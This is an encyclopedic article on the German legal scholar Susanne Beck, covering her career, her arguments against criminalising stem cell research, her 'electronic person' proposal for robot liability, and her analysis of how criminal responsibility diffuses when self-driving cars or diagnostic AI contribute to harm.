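# Susanne Beck: German criminal law scholar and the law of robotics

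## Training, doctorate and the path to the Hannover chair

Susanne Beck (born 1977) is a German legal scholar who works on criminal law and the law of robots and artificial intelligence. Since 2013 she has held the chair of criminal law, criminal procedure, comparative criminal law and legal philosophy at Leibniz Universität Hannover. Her main question is whom a court may blame for harm when a machine made part of the decision. She and the Würzburg professor Eric Hilgendorf edit the book series *Robotik und Recht* ("robotics and law"). *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht* (Beck, Kusche and Valerius 2020), the twentieth volume of that series, collects essays for the tenth anniversary of Würzburg's robotics law research centre.

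Beck wrote her doctorate on stem cells. While working on it, she formed doubts about using criminal law to govern new technology, and those doubts are the background to her later writing on robots.

### The German route to a law chair

German lawyers take two state examinations, the first at the end of university. They then complete a legal traineeship (Referendariat), two years of paid training in courts, a prosecutor's office, public administration and a law firm, part of which they may spend abroad. Those who pass the second examination, at the end of the traineeship, can become judges, prosecutors or attorneys.

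To become a professor, a candidate must also write a doctoral thesis, which in law is normally a whole book, and then, on the traditional route, a second major thesis called a habilitation. On the basis of the habilitation, a faculty grants permission to teach specific subjects. For example, the first entry in the law faculty's register in Universität Münster's *Habilitationen seit 1969* (2020) lists a thesis on the history of defective administrative acts and permission to teach public law and European law.

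After the habilitation, a candidate still has to wait for a university to offer a chair (a *Ruf*, or "call"), and in the meantime often stands in for a vacant professorship elsewhere. The wait varies a good deal. Kristina Peters, a criminal lawyer, completed her habilitation, stood in at Leipzig for a semester, received calls from Kiel and Münster and accepted the one from Münster, all in 2025, according to her *Lebenslauf*. Another criminal law professor waited two years between a habilitation in Frankfurt and a professorship, according to a *Lebenslauf* from the Universität zu Köln.

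Beck studied law in Würzburg and at the London School of Economics, where she took the LL.M., a master's degree in law. She very probably went to Sydney during her legal traineeship, the rest of which she did in Würzburg, and not as a student. ZKM's *Susanne Beck*, a detailed biography from the Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, places Sydney in the traineeship, while a shorter biography from the Silbersalz Festival, a science and media festival, lists it among the places where she studied. Two other sources support the ZKM version. For a lecture she gave in 2019, the University of Hamburg's *Lecture on July 3rd, 2019* (2019) lists only Würzburg and London as places of study. KrimDok's *Beck, Susanne 1977-*, a library record at Tübingen that cites both her own homepage and the Hannover faculty's page about her, lists the London LL.M. and no Australian degree. Stays abroad are common during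 the traineeship, and a two-line biography can easily describe one as study.

### Stem cells and the limits of punishment

She completed her doctorate in 2006. Würzburg's Robotics Law Research Centre, in its list of doctorates, gives the main title in English as *Stem cell research and criminal law*. The subtitle widens the subject to biotechnology in general, which raises the larger question of whether a state should use criminal law to control a field of research at all.

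Researchers obtain embryonic stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue, by destroying an embryo a few days old. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes that a crime. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 banned the import and use of embryonic stem cells in principle, but allowed permits for important research if the cells had been obtained before 1 January 2002. Section 13 of the Act made it a crime to import or use the cells without a permit.

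In spring 2007 a committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, prepared a hearing on whether to change this law. In *Stellungnahme zur rechtlichen Bewertung des Stammzellgesetzes*, Beck (2007) answered the committee's written questions and referred to the dissertation for two of her arguments, on the embryo's right to life and on German scientists who help with research abroad. She asked parliament to drop both the cut-off date and the criminal penalty.

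Her general argument is that criminal law is poorly suited to biotechnology. Criminal law traditionally punishes one person for a past act that injured someone else's legally protected interest, whereas biotechnology is international, commercially important and fast-changing, and its future is uncertain. A criminal statute has to define the dangerous act in advance so that people know what is forbidden, but with a new technology it is unclear which acts will be possible, let alone dangerous. Beck thought regular review sensible for the Stem Cell Act as a whole but awkward for its criminal provision, because a criminal law that changes all the time loses certainty and credibility. She also argued that punishment should rest on values people already share, and people disagreed about embryo research. She concluded that the state should criminalise a biotechnological act only if it affects an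 important interest that society agrees deserves protection, and only through a precise and workable rule.

Beck thought Section 13 failed this test, and her best example is a phone call. Under the general part of the German Criminal Code, someone who assists from Germany in an act abroad can be guilty even if the act is legal where it happens. Beck argued that this rule applied to the Stem Cell Act, while Albin Eser and Hans-Georg Koch had argued the opposite in a study for the German Research Foundation. If she was right, a scientist in Germany who phoned a colleague abroad with tips for a stem cell project might be committing a crime. Only a permit could make the call legal, and it is hard to see how anyone would show an authority that a phone call served research of high importance and had no alternative.

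She did not expect prosecutors to go after phone calls, because there was no victim to report the offence and prosecutors can drop minor cases. But she wrote that the mere possibility of a crime already made it harder for researchers to publish and raise public money, exposed them to bad press, and could discourage them from working with foreign colleagues. It was also bad for criminal law, because an offence that everyone knows the authorities will not pursue is only symbolic and may lead people to take other offences less seriously. She pointed out that nobody finds it odd that helping with a murder abroad by telephone is a crime. In her view, punishing a call sounds absurd in the stem cell case because the research itself is not wrong enough to deserve punishment. Limiting the offence to Germany would therefore not fix the underlying problem, though she wanted at least that change if parliament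 kept section 13.

Her case against the cut-off date is more technical and stronger. She argued that the embryos behind any importable cell line were already dead, and that it made no moral difference whether they had died before or after the date. Defenders of the date replied that imports raise demand and so lead to the destruction of more embryos. Beck granted that each import might raise that risk slightly. But the Act could hardly have been meant to limit demand, since it put no limit on the number of cell lines researchers could import and required the authority to issue a permit once the conditions were met. If the objection was to profiting from the destruction of embryos at all, consistency would require a ban on every use of the cells and on any therapy derived from them. She extended the point to in vitro fertilisation, which Germany permits and which rests on embryo research done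 abroad. Nor could human dignity justify the date, because an embryo destroyed before it had as much dignity as one destroyed afterwards. The date therefore seriously restricted the constitutional freedom of research with very little to justify it. The Mannheim medical lawyer Jochen Taupitz (2007), in *Beantwortung der Fragen gemäß Fragenkatalog A-Drs. 16(19)192*, also asked the committee to abolish the date.

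She also found contradictions further down in the text. The two Acts defined "embryo" differently, and only the Stem Cell Act's definition included a cloned cell that could develop into a human being, even without fertilisation. The Stem Cell Act therefore excluded stem cells from clones under all circumstances, which indirectly protected clones, while the Embryo Protection Act forbade anyone to let a clone develop and in effect required its destruction. The criterion that a cloned cell be able to develop into a human being was nearly useless in court, because proving it would require letting the cell develop, which was a crime.

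Beck wanted to replace section 13 with ordinary administrative law, keeping the permits and enforcing them with the usual administrative sanctions. An amendment of August 2008 moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and confined the offence to cells inside Germany, which was roughly her fallback position, but Parliament kept the penalty.

Only part of this reasoning applies to robots. The claim that stem cell research is not wrong enough to punish will not persuade someone who thinks an embryo has full human dignity, and it has no counterpart when a robot crushes a worker's hand, since everyone agrees that bodily injury matters. The other half of the argument, about rigid statutes, unpredictable techniques and offences built around a single offender, applies to robots at least as well as to cells. A drawback is that if legislators must wait for agreement before they use criminal law, they will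 mostly have to rely on other branches of law while a technology is new.

For injuries and damage, that other branch is mainly civil law. Because a criminal conviction blames a person, the German constitution permits punishment only for personal guilt. The court must find that the defendant acted with intent or, where the statute makes that enough, with negligence, which means causing foreseeable harm by failing to take the care the law requires. A civil court decides who pays for a loss, and the payer need not have done anything wrong. In Germany, the keeper of a car generally owes compensation when its operation injures someone, even if she made no mistake (lawyers call this strict liability), and her compulsory insurance covers the bill. Legislators can assign the cost of an accident to whoever can most easily bear it, but they cannot reassign guilt that way. *Intelligent Agents and the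 Law* (Beck, 2018), a set of slides for a talk, lists candidates for liability or responsibility when a medical AI system contributes to harm: the programmer, the producer, the clinic, the doctor, insurers and, with a question mark, society. Insurers and society can pay for an injury, but neither could stand trial for it in place of a negligent doctor. So if no individual was at fault, the victim may still get money even though the criminal court has nobody to convict. Beck's later work is largely about whether that is acceptable.

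### From Zhuhai to Hannover

After her doctorate, Beck taught in China as an assistant professor at United International College (UIC) in Zhuhai, founded jointly by Beijing Normal University and Hong Kong Baptist University. From 2008 to 2012 she was back in Würzburg as a research assistant, a normal post at German law faculties for someone with a doctorate who is working towards a habilitation. She began to work on robots there, at Hilgendorf's chair, which covered criminal law and procedure, legal theory, information law and legal informatics.

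Beck also published on subjects other than technology in those years. In 2009 she brought out a casebook on economic criminal law with her Würzburg colleague Brian Valerius. A shorter text by the two reports the criminal law scholar Thomas Vormbaum's views on gaps in criminal law, a subject close to that of her dissertation. Vormbaum distinguished the claim that criminal law is by nature incomplete from the demand that it should be, so that offences remain, in the Italian scholar Francesco Palazzo's image, islands in a sea of freedom. Karl Binding, a leading German criminal lawyer of the late nineteenth century, wanted by contrast to close the gaps. Beck's position on stem cells fits the demand for incompleteness, and it makes her unlikely to propose a new offence for each new machine.

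She then held posts in Gießen, Cologne and Wiesbaden. ZKM lists the places without the job titles; at that stage of a German career, they would typically be temporary professorships. KrimDok dates her habilitation to 2013, the year Hannover appointed her. It lists three of her books, including the dissertation, but gives no title for the habilitation thesis, and inferring its subject from her later work on robots would be a guess. She also declined a call to Frankfurt am Main.

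Beck's chair at Hannover covers criminal law generally, and AI is only part of her work there. The subject headings for her publications in KrimDok include doping, betting fraud in sport, illegal car races, corruption in health care and the crime of aggression. In 2022 she and four colleagues edited *Strafrecht in der Krise* ("criminal law in the crisis"), on what two years of the pandemic had shown about criminal law as a whole. One was Georgia Stefanopoulou, who joined Beck's chair in 2017, according to *Lebenslauf PD Dr. Georgia Stefanopoulou*. Their other joint work listed in Business School Berlin's *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2026) includes a handbook chapter on how law constructs gender, a set of teaching videos on the general part of criminal law, and an August 2025 blog post about people smugglers and dehumanisation in criminal law.

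Another collection, *Jenseits des Staates?* ("beyond the state?"), which she edited with Stephan Meder, is about rules that do not come from parliaments. According to the bookseller's description in Decitre's *Susanne Beck*, it covers the house rules of social networks, the German code of corporate governance, collective agreements at work and the regulations of sports federations, and how state law should treat them. Engineers work with many such rules in the form of technical standards, and a court deciding how careful a manufacturer should have been may well look at them.

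In the summer semester of 2023 she also taught legal philosophy through theatre, together with the theatre director Henri Hüster and another teacher. Universität Frankfurt's *Lehrtätigkeiten*, a list of that other teacher's courses, gives the title as "Rechtsphilosophie in der Praxis – Perspektivenwechsel durch Theater" (roughly "legal philosophy in practice: a change of perspective through theatre").

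## From stem cells to robots: Würzburg and the electronic person

In 2009, before Hilgendorf's robotics law centre in Würzburg existed, Beck published "Grundlegende Fragen zum rechtlichen Umgang mit der Robotik" ("basic questions about the legal treatment of robotics") in the law journal *Juristische Rundschau*. Simmler and Markwalder, two criminal lawyers at St. Gallen, cite the article on several points in *Guilty Robots?* (2018). One is what a robot is. The word comes from a Slavic term for work and first spread through fiction, and it still has no standard definition. Another is causation, and how to attribute harm to a particular person after a programming error. Beck also discussed brain pacemakers, implants that act directly on the brain and raise the question of whether the patient is still fully responsible for her actions.

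Simmler and Markwalder also cite her for warning that legal scholars who wait can only react to technology that already exists. Two years earlier she had told the Bundestag that criminal law should hold back while a technology is new. The two positions are compatible, since scholars can discuss a machine long before parliament makes any use of it a crime. She also wrote a paper on humans and robots living together, "Brauchen wir ein Roboterrecht?" ("Do we need a robot law?"), for a conference volume from the Japanese-German Center Berlin (JDZB).

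Her reasons for moving from stem cells to robots can only be inferred. In her chapter "Robotics and Criminal Law", in Hilgendorf and Feldle's *Digitization and the Law* (2018), she compared the debate about robots with earlier ones about the internet and biotechnology, and grouped them all under the "risk society", a term that the sociologist Ulrich Beck made popular in the 1980s. A set of slides from her time in Gießen and Würzburg shows a more direct connection. In *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen* ("the sense and nonsense of questions about status"), she used the dispute over the embryo's moral status as her first example before turning to the status of robots. So she carried arguments from one field into the other. But she may have taken the idea of framing the subject in terms of the risk society from Hilgendorf, who wrote his own law doctorate on the criminal liability of producers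 in the risk society, according to his profile at the University of Würzburg.

### The Würzburg project and the RobotRecht centre

In spring 2010 Hilgendorf and the roboticist Klaus Schilling started a project called "Robotik und Recht" with 200,000 euros from the German Research Foundation. The University of Würzburg's announcement, *Rechte und Pflichten von Robotern* (2010), begins with an elderly man whose wheelchair drives him into town by itself. The wheelchair swerves around an obstacle, and a cyclist falls and suffers serious head injuries. Is the man, the manufacturer or the programmer responsible?

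Beck was to work on the project and explained much of it to the university's reporter. She said insurers treated such a wheelchair like a moped, ignoring the fact that it drove itself. She also returned to the brain pacemaker, which had increased the sex drive in some Parkinson's patients, and asked whether the law could hold such a patient responsible for sexually coercing someone. The group mainly wanted to point out the problems and start a discussion. Three years of research might produce a kind of handbook, but she did not expect a catalogue of statutes.

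The research centre RobotRecht, which Hilgendorf founded in 2010 and still heads, grew out of this project. It was the first of its kind in Germany, as Beck and colleagues wrote in the preface to the anniversary volume. Usually about ten doctoral students worked there under him. They began with liability and the approval of new machines, including a high-tech wheelchair in an EU project on ageing and mobility. Automated driving soon became a second main subject, with Audi as a partner from 2013 and Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler in a later EU project. The foundation's grant was planned for three years but ran until 2016.

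The centre also advised manufacturers and users on legal risks at an early stage, according to Land der Ideen's *RobotRecht research centre*, the entry for an award the centre won in 2015. This closeness to industry fits Hilgendorf's view, stated in the 2018 volume, that technology law should support innovation and not prevent it. The anniversary preface adds that the law must set limits where necessary.

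Beck was a researcher on the Robotics Law Research Centre's founding project and later an editor, but she never headed the centre. The centre lists her stem cell thesis among its completed doctorates, but she finished it four years before the centre opened, so the listing is not evidence that she worked on robots as a doctoral student.

Beck wrote about electronic personhood with members of the group. *Issues of privacy and electronic personhood in robotics* (Gunther, Loffler and colleagues, 2012), a conference paper by Beck and five others, dealt first with data protection and then with the legal status of software agents and robots. Three of her co-authors, Jan-Philipp Günther, Severin Löffler and Florian Münch, were Würzburg doctoral students. Another, Christophe Leroux, was the lead author of a 2012 proposal for a European green paper (a document the European Commission uses to open a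 public consultation) on robot law. The proposal came from euRobotics, a European coordination project, and the centre helped to draft it, according to the University of Würzburg's *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013). Beck very probably contributed as well, since she was publishing on the same questions with Leroux that year. She later cited the proposal for the idea of a new legal actor.

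### The book series

Also in 2012, Beck edited *Jenseits von Mensch und Maschine* ("beyond human and machine"), a conference volume on ethical and legal questions about robots, artificial intelligence and cyborgs. It was the first in a series that she and Hilgendorf have edited ever since. The blurb, reproduced by the bookseller Alibris, discusses both machines that make decisions and people who have machine parts. Different contributors took up each topic. Hilgendorf asked whether robots can act culpably, and Malte-Christian Gruber wrote about full and partial legal subjects in electronic commerce. The criminal lawyer Beatrice Brunhöber wrote about individual autonomy and technology inside the body, according to Brunhöber's publication list.

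Later volumes contain many Würzburg dissertations and conference papers. *Digitization and the Law*, volume 15, came out of a 2017 conference that compared European and American law. By volume 20, the anniversary collection of 2020, the subject had widened well beyond robots with bodies. In her chapter, Beck considers whether using social bots or bought followers can amount to the deception that fraud requires. Other contributors wrote about predictive policing, fake news and self-defence involving robots. The series has since added artificial intelligence to its name, which is now *Robotik, Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht*. Volume 38 is Kızılırmak's dissertation, *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Hilgendorf supervised.

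### What an electronic person would be

The idea of the electronic person predates Beck's work. Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner discussed legal personality for software agents under German law in 2003, and she cites them. But her slides on status set out an unusually concrete version of the idea.

She began with a quotation from the philosopher John Sullins, who argued in 2006 that a robot is a moral agent if, at a reasonable level of abstraction, we must grant that it has autonomous intentions and responsibilities. Beck doubted that lawyers should start there. Lawyers had compared robots to tools, messengers, representatives, animals, companies and people. Each comparison supplies ready-made rules, which saves work, but it can also bring in categories that do not fit, and people's intuitions about robots come partly from science fiction. The alternative is to write a separate rule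 for each problem and do without a legal status for robots. Such rules would be more exact, but they would require endless separate debates and would not form a coherent system. As a compromise, Beck proposed a status that legislators would create based on what is useful, without first having to discover what a robot really is.

An electronic person in this sense is a legal entity attached to a machine, with duties and rights only in the area where the machine operates. The programmer, manufacturer, seller and user pay into a fund, and the machine might add "wages" of its own. The entity takes part in legal dealings in its own name and is itself liable for the resulting damage. A register similar to the German commercial register holds specified information about it. Anyone who can prove that one of the humans made a mistake may still be able to bring a claim against that person.

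In the wheelchair case, the cyclist could look up the wheelchair in the register and claim compensation from its fund. She would not need to find out whether the programmer or the manufacturer had made the decisive error, or whether anyone had. If she could prove that the programmer had been careless, she could sue the programmer as well.

Unlike a human being, this entity has an artificial and limited status. A human has legal rights in every area of life, and no legislator has to justify them by their usefulness. The entity is closer to a company, which is also a legal construction with its own assets. But a company's directors decide and act for it, whereas here the machine's own behaviour would create the obligations, and the people who pay into the fund need not be in business together. An electronic person also differs from a robot that a court could punish, because it could owe the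 cyclist money without being guilty of anything. Beck wanted to apply human concepts such as guilt and autonomy to machines only where this was unavoidable, and otherwise to use more neutral ones such as liability.

### Whether a machine can respond

Beck was more cautious about the idea in her 2018 chapter. She still thought that the legal system could create such an entity fairly easily, while the institutions that fund research, issue licences and insure machines took on more responsibility in the background. She also still saw a practical advantage in it, because when an accident is hard to trace to one of several people, the victim can claim from an entity that stands for all of them. She added that this would not solve every problem and that other solutions remained possible, such as making the user generally liable or letting society pay for the damage done by socially useful robots.

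Her doubt stems from the purpose of responsibility, which she argued requires whoever is held responsible to be able to "respond" for the wrong in a way that society accepts. Victims may find it easier to come to terms with an injury if they receive a human response to it. Society, too, needs someone to respond to violations that it would normally attribute to a person. Responding in this way requires some kind of freedom, at least from external force, and other qualities that depend on the society's moral and legal premises. Beck left open whether machines, or combinations of humans and machines, could ever do so.

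Beck further argued that people who let machines decide for them give up part of their social identity or, as she preferred to put it, rebuild it to include the machine. They use their autonomy to hand over part of it. If the law then calls the machine a person, it also influences what people understand by personhood. She concluded that legislators should make such changes consciously, not that they should avoid them.

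The argument about identity is hard to test, and listing a wheelchair by name on a register is unlikely to change anyone's idea of a person. Companies have long been legal persons without being mistaken for human beings. The argument about response is more useful because it shows that the fund can pay the cyclist's hospital bill but cannot explain itself to her or regret what happened.

Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, reached a similar boundary when they considered criminal punishment. They saw nothing extraordinary in civil liability for non-humans, but found criminal liability harder to justify, especially in Germany, which does not subject even companies to true criminal punishment. Under a stricter definition, an act requires a will that sets its own goals, and robots pursue goals that others have set. Guilt requires the ability to choose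 right over wrong, which the Federal Court of Justice in 1952 ascribed to every adult. Some German scholars instead explain guilt as a way of restoring public trust in a rule that the offender has called into question. Gless and colleagues thought that robots could not be guilty in this sense either, because an entity without a conscience cannot take part in an argument about norms or respond to reproach.

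A penalty would not work either. The owner or a liability fund would have to pay any fine, and destruction is no punishment for a machine that has no wish to go on existing. This objection would defeat any attempt to prosecute Beck's electronic person, since a fine would come out of money paid in by the programmer, the manufacturer, the seller and the user, some or all of whom might have done nothing wrong. Her proposal avoids the objection because it is limited to compensation. Hilgendorf made the same distinction when he told a newspaper that putting a robot on trial was "pure science fiction" but that he expected to see civil claims against machines, as reported in The Local's *Do robot lawyers dream of electric briefs?* (2012).

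Gless and colleagues limited their view to the robots of 2016 and accepted that machines capable of self-reflection might change it. Language models can now explain at length why an act is wrong, which weakens the claim that machines cannot handle moral reasons but not the claim that punishment would mean nothing to them. Simmler and Markwalder went further and argued that blameworthiness is a social construction, so a robot could be guilty once society treats robots as suitable bearers of responsibility. Beck's condition of a socially acceptable response brings her closer to their view, since it makes the answer depend partly on what people will accept. But acceptance would have to come first, and a legislator could not create it by passing a statute.

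### The European Parliament's proposal and the law in 2026

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, according to the law firm CMS's *Do robots have rights?*. It asked the European Commission to consider several solutions to the liability problem. One long-term option was to make at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots electronic persons, responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. The Commission could refuse if it gave reasons.

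In April 2018 a group of experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics attacked the idea in an open letter. They thought it overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing model of legal personality fitted. They argued that treating robots as persons in the way humans are would give them human rights, and that treating them like companies would require humans to represent and direct them.

The first objection does not apply to Beck's version, which does not derive the robot's status from that of a human. The second is more serious, because someone would have to hire a lawyer for the wheelchair and decide whether to settle with the cyclist. In her outline, Beck names people who pay into the fund but nobody who runs it. Legislators could appoint an administrator or an insurer, but the result would then look much like compulsory insurance, which German car owners already have even though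 cars are not legal persons.

The fund could also run out. A victim with large losses would then have to prove that one of the humans was at fault, and the difficulty of proving this was a main reason for having the fund. This is the weakest part of the scheme, and only a high minimum contribution or additional insurance would fix it.

In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics*, a position paper on the resolution, the lawyer Andrea Bertolini saw no basis for robot personhood as a claim about what robots are, but was willing to discuss it as a practical device, like the legal personhood of companies. He also pointed out that the word "robot" covers machines with very little in common, which makes a single body of rules impossible. Beck's proposal would then need different funds, and perhaps different duties, for a wheelchair and a trading program.

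As of December 2026, EU law does not recognise electronic persons. The Commission never proposed them, and in October 2020 Parliament itself adopted a resolution on AI liability based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. The AI Act of 2024 imposes its duties on those who develop, sell or use the systems. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects. The Commission also proposed a directive to help victims of AI systems prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The closest equivalent to Beck's register is the public database that the AI Act provides for many high-risk systems, which has no compensation fund.

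Criminal lawyers have also shifted their attention from AI systems to the people behind them. Kızılırmak devotes about sixteen pages to whether an AI system should be a legal person and well over two hundred to the criminal liability of the humans behind it.

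## Who is to blame when a machine shares the decision

At Hannover, Beck applied to robots the part of her stem cell argument that says courts look for a single offender in criminal cases. When a learning machine injures someone, the machine and many people have contributed to the accident, so a court can hardly attribute the harm to one person. Beck calls this the diffusion of responsibility. Her main texts on it are the chapter "Robotics and Criminal Law" in Hilgendorf and Feldle's volume and the 2020 article *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* in the *Zeitschrift für Internationale Strafrechtsdogmatik* (ZIS), an online criminal law journal.

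The ZIS article also describes a man whose Instagram photo attracts countless insults, each from someone who points out that everybody else wrote the same. Beck sets that case aside because groups of people have always done harm together. A learning machine adds a further difficulty because nobody can predict what it will decide in a given situation, and often nobody can work out afterwards why it decided as it did.

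### A taxi, a film and a white lorry

In her example, a manufacturer builds self-driving cars, and a programmer there writes the software for one of them. The approval authority tests the car, the manufacturer delivers it to its owner, and a taxi driver takes it out. On one trip he trusts the car, so he watches a film and ignores the traffic. A white lorry is standing across the road. The sun is shining on its tarpaulin and the sensors do not respond, a possibility the programmer had not thought of. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and badly injures a pedestrian on the pavement.

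This resembles a real crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer in bright daylight and its driver died. In the 2018 chapter, Beck observed that the public debate about a fatal Tesla accident calmed down mainly because the driver had been inattentive and had ignored Tesla's instructions. Her taxi case is harder because the victim is a bystander and the driver is working in someone else's car.

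In theory, a prosecutor must investigate everyone who may have committed an offence. Beck writes that in practice, investigators of collective events usually pick out a few people, for instance because the evidence against them is better or the public is interested in them. She wants lawyers to scrutinise this choice because it already largely determines who is held responsible.

Nobody in the taxi case meant to hurt the pedestrian, so the only realistic charge is negligence. That charge depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the accused met the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a person in that situation.

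### What a programmer can foresee

The more autonomous and dangerous a machine is, the easier it is to foresee that it will injure someone one day. With enough self-driving cars on the road, this is a statistical certainty. But the particular accident becomes harder to foresee, because the car's behaviour depends on training and experience as well as on written instructions. A programmer can be sure that her software will misread a scene somewhere without foreseeing which one, such as a lorry in the sun.

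Courts will therefore have to decide how specific foreseeability must be. If the general possibility of injury is enough, everyone who makes or uses such cars has foreseen their accidents and runs a high risk of conviction. Almost nobody could be convicted if the defendant must have foreseen the exact course of events. Beck asks courts to consider how probable, serious and specific the harm was, but she does not fix a point between these two standards. The answer will also change over time, since a programmer who worked after the Florida crash could hardly call a white lorry in sunlight unforeseeable.

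### Why an ISO norm does not settle the matter

To determine the standard of care, German courts ask what a reasonable person from the defendant's line of work would have done. They treat technical standards, especially those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its German counterpart, DIN, as an indication of the care required. Beck has several doubts about this approach for robots.

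One difficulty is that few such standards existed. Beck could cite only a handful, mainly on industrial robots and personal care robots, because the machines were still in development and their risks were largely unknown. Without a standard, a court can only ask what a reasonable person would have done, which is little help when the case involves a neural network.

She also distrusts the purposes of existing standards. In the chapter she quotes DIN's description of standards as "strategic instruments in competition" and cites a 1987 article by the lawyer Christoph Gusy, according to which standards put the market leader's interests before everyone else's and providers' interests before consumers'. The bodies that write the standards often lack democratic legitimacy and transparency. Lobbyists influence parliaments too, but voters can remove a parliament. For Beck this matters more in criminal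 law than elsewhere, because a court that convicts a defendant tells him that he broke a rule the whole of society accepts, and a standard that mainly serves one industry is not such a rule.

Beck still wants courts to consider the standards, because a society that depends on industry, research and hospitals cannot consistently reject all the rules by which they work, though she finds it hard to say where the standards' authority ends. Her doubts also raise a problem of fairness, because an engineer who followed every standard may still have been negligent, while most engineers believe that compliance keeps them within the law. German criminal law excuses a defendant whose mistake about whether the act was lawful was unavoidable. Beck thinks this could help researchers and programmers in particular, who do not profit directly from the robot's use and whose colleagues all share the same belief.

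### The five candidates

Beck does not go through the people in the taxi case one by one, but her criteria lead to rather different results for them.

The programmer could foresee errors in general but, on the facts given, did not think of this one. Her liability depends on whether a careful programmer would have tested the sensors against glare on a bright surface. If no standard required such a test, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she should have run it. Beck expects provable mistakes of this kind to remain the exception.

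German criminal law does not punish companies, so a case against the manufacturer means a case against individual managers. They had a duty to ensure adequate testing before the sale, and they knew more than the programmer about how the whole fleet behaved. Their duties continue after the sale. In a chapter for Richter, Drewitz and colleagues' *Zusammenwirken von natürlicher und künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), Beck and her former Hannover colleague Simone Tiedau give the example of a company that fails to recall a system after problems become known. If the managers had reports of cars failing to detect bright lorries and did nothing, the case against them would be stronger than the case against any other defendant.

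An official at the approval authority had to check the car properly against the rules in force and could foresee roughly what the tests showed. Because there were few standards to test against, the official would be hard to convict unless they had skipped part of the check. Beck's list of possible defendants (researcher, programmer, manufacturer, seller and user) does not include officials. The owner had to keep the car in working order and tell the driver what it could and could not do. An owner who knowingly let the drivers watch films would bear some blame, but otherwise the owner had only bought a car that the state had approved.

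The driver's duties under the German Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, depend on the type of car. In a car that only assists him, he must watch the road, so watching the film is a clear breach. In a highly automated car, he may turn his attention away from the traffic if he stays alert enough to take over when the system prompts him to or when obvious circumstances require it. However, the system will not prompt him about a lorry it has not detected. In Beck's view, someone asleep in a fully self-driving car is not driving it in the sense of criminal law, and a court could convict him only for failing to intervene, if he had a duty to do so.

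### The human in the loop

Many people want a human in the loop, a person who must supervise or confirm the machine's decision. Some lawyers conclude that this person should also answer for the result. Beck disagrees, and her objection is central to her argument.

In 2018 Beck wrote that the driver of an autonomous car needs at least 6 seconds to take over, and in the ZIS article she gave a range of 6 to 26 seconds, taken from a 2017 newspaper report. These figures are based on the cars and studies of that time. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in 6 seconds and about 360 metres in 26. A driver who took that long would have hit the lorry even without watching a film, and German courts do not convict for negligence if a careful person would have caused the same harm.

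She also argues that full liability for the user would defeat the purpose of the machine. People hand over decisions because they are too slow or know too little. If society accepts this and still punishes the user for every error, the user has to check everything and gains no relief. A driver would have to concentrate all the time, which is harder when sitting passively than when steering.

German legal scholars mostly hold that a court should attribute a harmful result to a defendant only if it appears as his own "work". Beck thinks that when a machine has sorted the options in advance and its suggestion has biased the person choosing, the result is usually more the machine's work than the human's. Her proposed rule of thumb is that the harder it is, psychologically or physically, to decide against the machine, the less a court should attribute the outcome to the human. She mentions Facebook's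 moderators, who had three seconds to judge a post and saw none of its context.

In her Zurich lecture *KI-gestützte Diagnosesysteme* (2019), Beck described a radiologist who picks a diagnosis from a learning system's suggestions without being able to follow the reasons for them. The diagnosis is wrong, and the treatment harms the patient. The system had left out the right diagnosis because it seemed very improbable on the data, so the radiologist could not have picked it from the list even with plenty of time.

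Beck adds that the human in the loop often did not choose to use the machine. The abstract of her 2019 lecture at the University of Hamburg uses the taxi driver as an example. According to the 2018 chapter, his job may depend on the car.

The argument is convincing for the moderator and the radiologist, but less so for the taxi driver, because nobody made him watch a film. Another passage of the ZIS article suggests how a court could deal with him. German law can blame a man for what he does when he is too drunk to be responsible, by going back to the moment he started drinking. Beck asks whether the same reasoning covers a patient who switches on his brain pacemaker knowing that it may lead him to commit crimes. She hesitates, because he has a good reason to switch it on, and suggests blaming him instead for not taking reasonable precautions when he does. By analogy, the driver had a good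 reason to let the car drive but none to start the film, so a court could blame him for the film alone, if watching the road would have made a difference.

### Four ways to allocate liability

The 2018 chapter lists four ways in which the law can respond when an autonomous robot injures someone:

- One party, such as the user, is always liable. Beck notes that German law treated parking sensors this way, citing a Munich court decision of 2007.
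- Only a party who provably made a mistake is liable.
- The people behind the robot form a new legal entity, the electronic person, which is liable in their place.
- Society bears the damage, for example where the robots are socially useful.

In the taxi case, the pedestrian would get money from the user, the entity's fund or the state under three of these rules, but quite possibly nothing under the rule that requires proof of a mistake. A criminal court can use only that last rule, because it can punish only personal guilt. So the more contributors there are, the more likely the court is to acquit them all.

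Beck favours defining an admissible risk, a danger that society accepts for the sake of an activity's benefits. Someone who keeps to the conditions set for that risk is not liable for harm that happens anyway. Ordinary driving already works like this, and Hilgendorf, in the same volume, also applies the idea to automated systems. Beck wants society to negotiate the conditions separately for each area of life. The negotiators would ask who benefits from the machine, how well the people involved can control it, and whether they have used every conceivable means of reducing the danger. People who knowingly take part can accept a higher risk for themselves than may be imposed on a pedestrian who never agreed to take part.

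Beck's proposal has a clear advantage over arguing about foreseeability after the accident, because the programmer knows in advance what she has to do and the court asks whether she did it. But someone must write the conditions down. Beck calls for a transparent public discussion of where the benefits outweigh the dangers, though the public is unlikely to debate how sensors should perform in low sun. Engineers will decide that, probably in the standards bodies she distrusts, so her proposal needs a public authority to review their work.

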